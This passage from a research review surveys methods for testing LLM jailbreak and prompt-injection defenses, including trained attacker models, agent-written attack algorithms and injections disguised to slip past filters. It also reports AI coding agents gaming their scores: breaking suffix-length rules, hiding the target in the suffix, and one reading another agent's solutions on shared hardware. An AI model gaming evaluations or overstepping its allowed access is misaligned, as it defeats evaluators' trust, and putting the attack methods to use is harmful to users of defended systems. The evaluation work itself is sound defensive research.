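Stored attacks are also useful for tracking changes in a product. If a company runs the same ones after every update, it can see whether an old weakness has come back. An adaptive attack is poorly suited to this, because a higher success rate might only mean that the attackers did better this time. In the government tests, for example, the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the stored attacks much better than the previous version did. That was a real improvement, even though it didn't protect the model from new attacks.

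Common tests are also useful because without them, researchers often cannot compare or repeat results. Xu and colleagues criticize jailbreak research for lacking standard benchmarks and reproducible methods, and they recommend both shared benchmarks and a continuous search for new attacks.

### Defenses that fail an easy test

A fixed suite can also save researchers from having to design a better attack. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defenses in *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026) without tailoring any attack to them. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and ran them on six open models. They argue that a defense whose assumptions fail against such prompts "cannot appeal to adaptive robustness as an excuse".

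The argument is sound because an attacker who knows about a defense can still use a public prompt. If S is the set of attacks in a suite and A is the larger set that the threat model allows, then

share of requests broken by something in S ≤ share of requests broken by something in A

Apart from errors by the judge, a tailored attack can only add to the failures already found. If public prompts easily beat a defense, no further testing is therefore needed to refute a claim that it is generally robust.

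Five of the six defenses faced single prompts. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some of the words and asks the model to fill them in, and Semantic Smoothing rephrases the prompt in several ways. The other three also appear in JailbreakBench. The averages cover all six models, but nearly all the successful attacks were on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1:

| Defense | Average ASR | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
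| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

No defense helped much on average. Pratap and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions behind each design. Most of the defenses were designed to counter suffix attacks like GCG. Erase-and-Check, for example, relies on deleting the suffix to expose the harmful request. The public prompts wrap the request in a fluent story or role-play, so there is no separate suffix to delete. Erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt gave exactly the same average success rate. The perplexity score never crossed the filter's threshold in 3,000 checks.

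Not all of these failures contradict the inventors' claims. The perplexity filter's inventors had warned that it would not work on prompts written by people. Still, a test that reveals this limit and takes little effort to run is valuable to someone choosing a defense.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defenses sometimes make models less safe, because 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense had a higher attack success rate than the undefended model. The evidence for this is weaker. With the perplexity filter, the rate on Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5%. A filter can only block a prompt, so it could not have caused that rise, which more likely came from random variation or some other difference between the runs. The largest increase, from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, is more plausibly an effect of the defense because SmoothLLM alters the prompt. It is statistically significant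 on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but Pratap and colleagues did not correct for making 30 comparisons.

The sixth defense monitors conversations, in which an attacker can spread a request over several turns. It raised an alarm in only 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak, and in 15% of those that didn't. Without a defense, DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single prompts, but it was jailbroken in 76% of these conversations, so its perfect score on one kind of stored attack was a very poor guide to how it would handle another.

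### How to read a low score

A low success rate on a fixed suite supports only the conclusion that these attacks rarely work on this system when run in this way. If a stored attack fails on all 100 requests in a random sample, its true success rate on similar requests is probably below 3%, because an attack with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Running the same attack on 10,000 requests would ​give a much more precise estimate of its success rate, but no information about how well a new attack would work.

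Even the narrow conclusion is evidence for the defense only if the same attacks work without it. With no defense, four of the six models in Pratap's audit refused every prompt, and GPT-5 Mini likewise resisted AgentDojo's stored attack. A defense cannot improve such models' scores, so evaluators need a more vulnerable model or a stronger attack.

Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. The government team repeated five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Narisetty and colleagues cite a similar result for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure is lower, probably because some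 tasks are much harder to attack than others. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using only the single-attempt success rate, and have to measure that risk with repeated attempts.

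## Can one trained attacker serve as the standard jailbreak test?

Stored attacks go out of date, and an expert has to spend time designing each tailored one. A language model trained to attack other models might avoid both problems, because it could learn from each new target without anyone redesigning it. The most explicit proposal of this kind is Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which a team in Munich published in June 2026 and later revised. The paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, presents IHO as a practical step towards an equivalent of AutoAttack.

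### Jailbreak-R1

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, had already trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write jailbreaks. They used reinforcement learning, in three stages:

1. The attacker learns from 2,000 examples based on existing jailbreaks.
2. It practises writing prompts that differ from one another but still ask for the intended thing.
3. It attacks three deliberately weakened copies of a target model, starting with the weakest. Against the original model, successes were too rare for the attacker to learn much.

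The attacker's success rate on HarmBench requests ranged from 36% against Claude 3.5 to 89.5% against Vicuna, and the attacker beat seven other attacks on all eight models tested. But Guo and colleagues also took several hundred of their training requests from HarmBench, so this was probably not a clean test on new requests.

Training the attacker further on a single target, Llama 2 7B, made little difference. Its success rose by 3.8% on that model and fell by 4.3% on Llama 3 8B. Guo and colleagues also warn that safety filters can easily detect the attacker's prompts.

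### IHO's six requirements

The IHO team wants a standard attack to be:

- black-box, so that it needs only the target's answers
- adapting, so that it adjusts itself to the target
- efficient, counting all the computation, including any training and judging
- transferable to new models and new requests
- harmful, meaning that it gets seriously harmful answers and improves with more computation
- applicable, meaning that it takes little human work to set up and few queries to the target

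AutoAttack would not meet all of these requirements, since it needs gradients and starts from scratch on every image. The list also leaves out reproducible results and a variety of attacks, which are two of AutoAttack's strengths.

The team argues that adaptive attacks on language models take too much work to write for every defense, so it deliberately settles for an adapting attack. This is a compromise because IHO learns only which prompts get high scores. It may exploit a flaw without anyone understanding it, or miss one that an expert would notice.

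### How IHO trains the attacker

The attacker is LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in one at a time, using the text on both sides. An earlier attack, called inpainting, used the same model without training it to attack. IHO trains it on a particular target in six cycles, each with four steps:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts of 32 tokens each, or about 256 for each of 60 harmful requests, and the target answers them.
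2. A judge called StrongREJECT scores every answer from 0 to 1. Refusals get zero, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are.
3. For each request, IHO pairs the eight or so highest-scoring prompts with the same number of lowest-scoring ones. It uses a prompt as a good example only if its score was at least 0.35.
4. Training makes the attacker more likely to write the better prompt in each pair and less likely to write the worse one.

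The next cycle starts with the improved attacker, which may now succeed on requests that it couldn't break before. Written out, the goal is to find the attacker settings θ that maximize

(1/|B|) Σ_b E[ h(b, y) ]

where B is the set of requests, b is one request, y is the target's answer to a prompt that the attacker wrote for b, and h is the judge's score. E is the average over the prompts and answers that the two models might produce.

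IHO can't follow the gradient of this score, because it sees only the target's finished text. It uses direct preference optimization instead, with the loss

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(p⁺) / π₀(p⁺) ) − log( π(p⁻) / π₀(p⁻) ) ] )

Here p⁺ is the better prompt and p⁻ the worse one, π is the attacker's current probability of writing a prompt, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the attacker becomes twice as likely to write p⁺ and half as likely to write p⁻, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1, the value used in the main tests. The method is called indirect because the judge's scores only decide which prompts form the pairs and don't appear in the formula.

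### Results on defended models

The team used the 100 harmful behaviors from JailbreakBench, 60 for training and 40 for testing on new requests. In the main comparison, attacks normally got 512 attempts per request, and an answer counted as a success only if StrongREJECT scored it above 0.8. IHO succeeded on an average of 68% of requests across the target models, compared with 52% for Jailbreak-R1, 43% for inpainting and 36% for PAIR.

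The strict threshold was necessary to distinguish between the eight open systems. With a threshold of 0.5, IHO broke all 60 training requests on seven of them and 59 on the other.

The team also used the expected volume under the surface (EVUS), a score that doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It averages the success rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and all numbers of attempts up to the limit. Suppose an attack makes four attempts at a request. If every answer scores 0.49, the attack success rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 0%. If one answer scores 0.51 and the others zero, the rate is 100%. EVUS is 0.49 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, which better reflects how much harmful content the attacks produced.

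IHO did about as well on the 40 new requests as on the training requests. Against Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful processing, IHO's EVUS was 0.79 on the training requests and 0.80 on the new ones. With an added filter that checks both prompts and answers, the figures were 0.74 and 0.76. Other attacks also scored higher on the new requests, so these were slightly easier, but IHO had clearly not just memorized prompts for the training requests.

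An attacker trained on one model often works on another. On robust targets, attackers trained on other models mostly scored an EVUS above 0.70, while the competing attacks scored between 0.44 and 0.64. Transfer was much weaker between models of very different robustness. Robust models refused prompts from an attacker trained on an easy target, and an attacker trained on a robust target also lost effectiveness on easier ones.

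The revised version adds GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model that the team accessed through Z.ai's online interface. A filter whose design is not public protects the model. Each attack had 128 attempts per request. IHO succeeded considerably more often than the other attacks, without any changes for this defense.

### A reversal in the ranking of defenses

The strongest argument for a better standard attack comes from three defended models in these tests. One uses Circuit Breakers. The other two use latent adversarial training (LAT) and continuous adversarial training (CAT), which train a model against changes to its internal values instead of changes to the text. These are the numbers of training requests, out of 60, that two attacks broke under the strict threshold:

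| Attack | Circuit Breakers | LAT | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) | 25 (42%) |
| IHO | 37 (62%) | 33 (55%) | 34 (57%) |

Circuit Breakers is the strongest of the three defenses against Jailbreak-R1, clearly ahead of CAT, but the weakest against IHO.

The evidence that the old ranking fails under IHO is much stronger than the evidence for the new one. IHO's results for the three defenses differ by at most four requests, which could easily be chance. Circuit Breakers' 17-request lead over CAT under Jailbreak-R1 is too large to be easily explained by chance, and it disappears under IHO. The comparison also mixes differences in defenses with differences in base models, because the CAT model is based on Llama 2 and the other two on Llama 3.

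Other attacks give still other orders. The next table uses the laxer threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | Circuit Breakers | LAT | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7% | 48% | 5% |
| Best-of-N | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, with 512 attempts | 48% | 68% | 80% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 50% | 85% | 97% |
| Inpainting | 83% | 80% | 68% |
| IHO | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark with only Best-of-N would suggest that LAT and CAT are perfectly robust. One with only PAIR would rank CAT last.

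Apart from the judge's errors, an attack success rate is a lower bound on the true rate, which is how often the best possible attacker would succeed. Lower bounds of 13%, 22% and 42% are compatible with any order of the true rates. A suite reliably ranks defenses only if its best attack comes close to the true rate for each defense, or falls short by about the same amount for all of them. Running more weak attacks doesn't guarantee either condition. A stronger attack could overturn IHO's ranking too.

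### Dependence on the judge

HarmBench and JailbreakBench don't let an attack use the official judge during its search. IHO trains on StrongREJECT's scores, and its main results use the same judge, so the attacker could have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. To check, the team rescored the answers to the 40 new requests with HarmBench's judge. This table compares IHO's EVUS with that of inpainting:

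| Target | StrongREJECT, inpainting | StrongREJECT, IHO | HarmBench's judge, inpainting | HarmBench's judge, IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Circuit Breakers and filter | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| LAT | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| CAT | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

IHO is ahead under both judges, so training did make the attacker stronger. On CAT, the gain is 0.24 with either judge. On Circuit Breakers, it falls from 0.22 to 0.05 when the judge changes. Much of IHO's advantage on this defense therefore depends on the judge, though the team sees no sign that IHO exploited its judge.

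A human check gives another view. For each attack and target, one person labelled up to 100 answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8. If p is the share that were really harmful and K the number of accepted answers for a request, the team estimates the probability that at least one was harmful as

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Averaging this over all the requests gives a corrected success rate.

The largest error was for inpainting, one of IHO's competitors, on Circuit Breakers. The judge counted 22 of the 60 training requests as broken, but the annotator confirmed only seven. The paper's warning that judges can overstate attack success rates by up to 213% comes from this case. After the correction, IHO still did considerably better than the strongest alternative.

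The correction assumes that the judge is equally reliable on every request. Suppose the judge accepts ten answers to each of two requests, and all ten are harmful for one request and harmless for the other. The true success rate is 50%, but with p = 0.5 the formula gives 99.9%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges are consistently wrong on some behaviors, so this is a realistic concern. Also, with a single annotator, nobody can tell how often another person would have disagreed.

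The objective also has a weakness, because it rewards a high average score, while an attacker needs only one success. A prompt that always scores 0.5 has a higher average than one that scores 0.9 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. But only the second can pass the 0.8 threshold, and it almost certainly would in 512 attempts.

The team may have seen this happen when it applied the same training loop to PAIR's attacker. Against Circuit Breakers, the average score on the training requests rose from 0.073 to 0.313, but the success rate fell. The team suspects that the attacker learned to ask for milder things that the model would provide more often. In one of IHO's own published examples, the goal was a poem praising the Nazi party, and the model wrote a poem about the resilience of an unnamed "party". The judge gave it 0.40, which is well short of a success but high enough for the prompt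 to serve as a good example in training.

### Retraining for each target

Evaluators can use IHO as a test in two ways. They can run an already trained attacker on a new model, which is quick and gives every model the same test, but the result then depends partly on how similar the new model is to the one the attacker trained on. They can also retrain the attacker on each target, which is closer to AutoAttack because the same algorithm optimizes afresh each time. SEML-Lab's *IHO LAT Llama 3 8B*, the download page for one of the trained attackers, recommends retraining on the system under test for maximum strength.

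Retraining IHO takes many more queries than the limit of 512 attempts suggests. Before those attempts begin, six cycles of 15,360 prompts use 92,160 answers from the target, or 1,536 per training request, and IHO needs further answers to decide when to stop each cycle. Jailbreak-R1 ran as released, with no retraining on any target. The comparison therefore shows how IHO performs after extensive training on a target, but not that it learns better from the same number of queries. The transfer results are fairer in this respect because neither attacker had trained on the target.

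Evaluators can send tens of thousands of harmful requests to a model they run themselves, but doing so on a commercial service may get their account closed. The IHO team had an account suspended during testing. An outside evaluator would need the company's permission, which makes it harder to check the company's claims independently.

The evidence on efficiency is mixed. In one comparison, IHO needed 11 prompts per request to reach a 30% success rate and Jailbreak-R1 needed 71, not counting training for either. The paper also estimates that IHO used nearly 70 times less computation than Jailbreak-R1 to write those prompts. But that estimate multiplies the computation for each Jailbreak-R1 prompt by 75, apparently by mistake, since 75 is the number of inpainting steps. Without that factor, the two attacks use about the same amount of computation.

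IHO's prompts are also limited to 32 tokens, which limits the compute the attack needs but leaves no room for a long story or an elaborate disguise. IHO also does not hold a conversation with the target. A low score would therefore be weak evidence that the target resists attacks like ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several messages.

### Red-TTT

Another approach is to keep training the attacker during the attack. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same attacker for every request and divides 120 attempts into 15 rounds of eight. After each round, it scores the target's answers and updates a small set of weights added to the attacker, so a slightly different model writes the next eight prompts. It discards the updates before the next request.

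Their training rule takes into account that an attack needs only one success. If r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for the prompts in a round, plus up to two of the best prompts from earlier rounds, the weight of prompt i in the update is

Aᵢ = exp(β·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·rⱼ) − 1/n

Training makes a prompt more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. The constant β rises from one-third in the first round to 5 in the last. Suppose three prompts have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, their weights are about +0.33, −0.09 and −0.24, so the middle prompt becomes only slightly less likely. With β = 5, the weights are about +0.66, −0.33 and −0.33, so training favours only the best prompt. Training therefore explores more widely in early rounds than in later ones.

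Hu and colleagues compared this with making 120 attempts without updating the attacker. They used 200 HarmBench requests, four target models and three starting attackers, one of them Jailbreak-R1. The average success rate rose from 55.9% to 72.4%, with gains of 9 to 23 points in all 12 combinations. Starting from Jailbreak-R1, the results were:

| Target | One attempt | 120 attempts, no updates | 120 attempts, Red-TTT |
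|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.0% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.0% | 47.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.0% | 58.5% | 76.5% |

Training an attacker in advance therefore doesn't remove the benefit of training it further on each request. Red-TTT also kept a lead of about 13 points when Hu and colleagues protected Llama 3 8B with any of three input filters.

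In some ways, Red-TTT is closer to AutoAttack than IHO is. It has a fixed budget of 120 attempts for every request, including the ones the attacker learns from. However, this budget doesn't count the additional queries in which the target model grades its own answers as part of the reward.

Red-TTT is sensitive to its settings. On Llama 3 8B with the simplest attacker, it reached 66%, compared with 49% for the same number of attempts without updates. Dividing the attempts into three rounds of 40 gave 46%, and 30 rounds of four gave 50%. Leaving out the best earlier prompts also gave 46%. The default settings worked on all four targets, as a parameter-free test requires, but small changes to them can remove the whole advantage.

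Red-TTT has the same problem with judges as IHO, because HarmBench's judge contributes to both the reward and the final score. Hu and colleagues rescored the simplest attacker's answers with Gemini 3 Flash, using the same instructions as HarmBench's judge. On gpt-oss-20b, Red-TTT's success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, and its lead over the attacker without updates fell from 20 points to 4. On Llama 3 8B, the lead fell from 17 points to 8. Red-TTT stayed ahead on every target, but the choice of judge can greatly change how vulnerable a model appears.

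Nobody appears to have compared IHO and Red-TTT directly. Their published results use different requests, budgets and judges, and Hu and colleagues do not cite IHO. There is little sign that other groups use IHO, although its code and several trained attackers are public. SEML-Lab's page for the attacker trained on LAT lists 14 downloads in the previous month.

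## Can AI agents produce a tailored attack for every defense?

IHO and Red-TTT train an attacker's weights against each target, but the method of attack stays the same. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write programs, run them and read the results, can change the method too. A standard test could therefore fix the procedure and let the attack differ for every defense. Evaluators would give the same agent the same starting materials and budget each time, then measure how well its best attack worked on cases it had not practised on.

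The automated searches for image defenses could only combine parts that people had supplied. An agent can also write new parts.

### Claudini

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, tried this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the code and scores of 33 published attacks, including GCG and PRS. The agent did not write jailbreaks itself. It wrote algorithms that search for a suffix, in a loop:

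1. It read the existing algorithms and their results.
2. It proposed a variant and wrote the code.
3. It ran the variant on a few practice targets.
4. It used the score to decide what to try next.

The score was the kind of loss that GCG uses, which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce a chosen output. Within each experiment, every algorithm had the same suffix length and the same computing budget, so none could win just by running longer. One of the budgets was 10¹⁷ operations, for a suffix of 15 tokens and a target output of 10. A forward pass on 25 tokens through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about

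2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 25 = 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations

so this budget covers about 286,000 passes, slightly more than a standard GCG run.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether messages break a safety policy. The attack had to make it pass a harmful request as safe. In the first of two independent runs, the agent practised on a single request and cut the loss from 4.969 to 1.188 in 96 experiments. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best algorithms from the two runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier attack. The paper's first version reported 40% for the agent and at most 10% for earlier attacks. The absolute rates seem to depend heavily on how the team ran the test, but the agent's lead is about 30 points in both versions.

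In the second experiment, the agent looked for algorithms that work on many models. Its task was to make a model output ten random tokens. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can lower the loss. Panfilov and colleagues then used the resulting algorithms, unchanged, for prompt injection against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The injected text had to make the model output one particular word. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier attack reached 82% after tuning.

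That tuning checked whether the earlier attacks did worse simply because they had bad settings. The team ran Optuna, a standard program for choosing settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier attacks. By its sixth experiment, the agent had beaten the best result from all those trials. Optuna's best settings also carried over poorly to new targets.

The agent's advantage varies a lot between models, however. This table gives the loss on new random targets, where lower is better, for one of the agent's two best algorithms. The earlier attacks have some advantage here because a different one may be the best in each row:

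| Model | Best earlier attack, default settings | Best earlier attack, tuned | Agent's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

On Qwen, the loss of 0.27 means the model gives each desired token a probability of about 76%, compared with 11% for the best tuned attack. On Llama 2, the agent's algorithm does worse than several older attacks, even though the agent spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma 2, it does worse than the unmodified version of an attack it was built from. Its average loss is still lower than that of any single earlier attack (1.85, compared with 2.51), but an evaluator should run it alongside the old attacks.

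### Borrowed ideas and gamed scores

Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithms among the agents' attacks. The agents mostly merged published attacks and adjusted the settings, and their few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had got stuck. Claude and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, separately arrived at the same combination of two earlier attacks, with different values for three settings.

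The agents also depended on the library of earlier attacks, and their results were much worse when they started with GCG alone. People had spent years developing attacks of this type, and no such library would exist for an unfamiliar kind of defense.

The agents also gamed the score. After about 95 versions in the first safeguard run, Claude stopped improving the algorithm and began searching for lucky random seeds, using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, and starting each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The practice loss fell to 0.028, but the attacks did no better on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 was putting the random target into the starting suffix, which was long enough to hold it. This gave an extremely low loss even on new random targets, but on MetaSecAlign the algorithm did worse than the tuned older attacks. In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered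 that a Claude agent was using the same processors, looked up its solutions and tried to build on them. The team had to stop that run and rewind it.

Testing on new targets exposed the first kind of cheating but not the second, which became obvious only on a different task. A standard procedure would therefore need held-out tasks as well as held-out examples, and someone would need to read the agent's code.

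*Claudini* is also limited to white-box attacks. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) avoids this by having Claude Code rewrite a program that produces jailbreak prompts and sends them to commercial models. The paper compares three levels of freedom for the agent over 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. In the later cycles, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. Creating two sets of 200 prompts took about 15 hours and cost $116, but these sets will go out of date like any other stored prompts.

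The agent in this system learns from three language-model judges, so their mistakes can mislead it. With the first scoring instructions, only 66.5% of the answers the judges accepted were harmful according to human labels. Gautam and colleagues rewrote the instructions, which raised that share to 91.3%.

### The minimum bar

Panfilov and colleagues argue that agent-written attacks should be the "minimum" pressure that any new defense has to withstand, and that a defense that fails has no credible claim to robustness. The second claim is mostly right, because it doesn't matter who wrote an attack if it succeeds within the threat model. Cost is also a weaker reason to skip such tests than it was, since the agents ran on ordinary subscriptions of $20 to $200, although each run also used five data-center GPUs.

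In the MetaSecAlign tests, the algorithms worked directly on tokens, and the team did not check that each suffix would produce the same tokens when typed as text. Some of the successful attacks may therefore be impossible under a threat model where the attacker can send only text, which makes the 100% success rate a doubtful estimate of the real risk. MetaSecAlign is still not secure, though, because Nasr and colleagues had already broken it with a text-only search.

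If a defense survives an agent's attack, that shows much less. The MetaSecAlign attack was not tailored to that defense, and even in the safeguard experiment, people chose the loss and the agent only had to minimize it. For many defenses, choosing what to attack is the hard part. Against JBShield, for example, attacking the model's tendency to refuse achieved little, while attacking one of JBShield's own signals often worked. An agent that could only improve the search might have worked only on the first approach.

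### Attacks on published image defenses

*AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, tests more of an expert's work. An agent receives the code of an image defense, optionally the paper that introduced it, and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images that stay within the usual limits. A program then measures the defense's accuracy on them, so the result needs no judge. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the original images.

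The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. Its creators found 211 suitable papers with public code, but most of the code would not run even after several hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

General-purpose coding agents of the time broke none of the defenses. The benchmark's creators then built an agent that works through four steps, which also shows where it gets stuck. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real implementations:

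| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get its scores | 31 |
| Make the whole defense differentiable, so that gradients exist | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a many-step attack that breaks the defense | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defenses before the attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. When an agent computed a gradient but still failed, the cause was usually gradient masking that it did not recognize or could not fix.

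The latest published scores come from the version that *AutoAdvExBench*'s creators presented at a conference in July 2025:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Real implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models score almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the real defenses. Most of that progress would not have shown up in a test made only of exercises.

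These scores are well over a year old, and current agents are much better at working with unfamiliar code, so they could probably score far above 37% now. They are still unlikely to reach 100%, because the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps well over half of its accuracy under AutoAttack and so would not count as broken under this rule. Several of the defenses also have published breaks, which a newer model may have seen in training. Giving the agent the attack paper barely helped in 2025, but a stronger agent might make better use of it. It could then score well by repeating known attacks, which would be weak evidence that it could break a new defense.

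### AutoDojo

For prompt injection, *AutoDojo* (June 2026) rewrites the attack text for each defense. It starts by trying existing injections on the defended agent. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro by default, uses the results to guess what kind of defense is present and writes a new injection. After six rounds, the program keeps the best new one. It is given only the success rate of each attempt and isn't told which defense is in place. The same injection has to work for many different user requests, because a real attacker usually can't know what the user will ask.

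The main tests used 389 cases from AgentDojo. This table compares AgentDojo's stored attack with the new injections for two of the five models tested:

| Defense | GPT-4o mini, stored attack | GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
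| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 14.4% | 26.5% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The largest increases are against filters such as PIGuard and DataFilter. The stored attack consists of blunt commands, which PIGuard removes. In one successful attack, the new text looked like an ordinary part of a bill and had no sentence that read as a command, so the filter let it through. DRIFT, Progent and CaMeL restrict what the agent may do, so rewording the injection helps much less. CaMeL's result is near-perfect, but with it GPT-4o mini completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defense.

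The new injections also succeeded more often when users let the data determine more of what the agent did. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the gap suggests that changing the mix of tasks could change a defense's score considerably.

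Where a defense is weak or absent, AutoDojo often does worse than the stored attack. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate is almost 16 points lower. This is partly because the program must return a new injection, even if one of those it started with worked best. The rule is meant to measure what the rewriting adds. The rewritten injections are also worded more subtly, which makes an agent less likely to obey them when there is no filter.

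A real attacker has no reason to follow this rule. To estimate the risk, evaluators should count a case as broken if either the stored attack or the new one succeeds, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

A low score can also reflect the small budget. The much longer search by Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard in 71% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while AutoDojo scored 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and counting rules differ, but the gap is too large to treat 4.6% as evidence that PIGuard is secure.

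Another warning sign was that the success rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when the optimizer received more information, including PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure. The optimizer concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent then ignored. Extra information should not make an attack weaker, so this one was probably well short of the best possible attack.

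### Reproducing a test run by an agent

AutoAttack gives almost the same result every time, but an agent may write a different program in every run. The two safeguard runs by Panfilov and colleagues produced quite different algorithms, one merging two published attacks and the other extending GCG. Their success rates of 75% and 80% differ by only two requests out of 40, which is encouraging, but two runs are too few to show how much results normally vary.

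*AutoDojo* reports a single run for each setting. Sampling error alone is considerable. If the 389 cases were independent, a success rate of 28% would have a standard error of

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 389) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because many cases share the same injection. Using two other models as the optimizer gave 26.2% and 24.9%, and doubling the number of rounds to 12 gave 30.8%. None of these differences from the default of 28.0% is large enough to rule out chance. AutoDojo's creators acknowledge the lack of repeated runs and say that they base their findings only on large gaps.

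The choice of agent can matter far more. In the random-token experiment on Qwen, the best algorithms by Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had losses of 0.24 and 0.26 on new targets. GPT-5.5 reached 2.10 after the team forbade its shortcut, and GLM 5.1 reached 3.64, worse than an older attack tuned with Optuna. A defense might therefore pass the same test with one agent and fail it with another. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which language models attack other models over several rounds, found that three attackers together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Using several agents would make a test stronger and less dependent on any one model.

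To make such a test repeatable, evaluators would have to fix the model version, the software around it, its instructions and its starting library. They would also have to set the number of experiments, tokens and amount of computation allowed for each attack. *AutoAdvExBench* doesn't limit attempts or cost, but it strongly encourages people to report both. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* contains the agents' logs from that benchmark, which show what each model tried against each defense.

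A successful break is easy to confirm if the attack is published, because anyone can run the saved program or inputs against the defense, even if the agent that produced them no longer exists. A failure to break a defense, which is the result its inventors most want to publish, is much harder to check. Another team would have to repeat the whole search, which they can't do if the agent was a commercial model that the company has since withdrawn.

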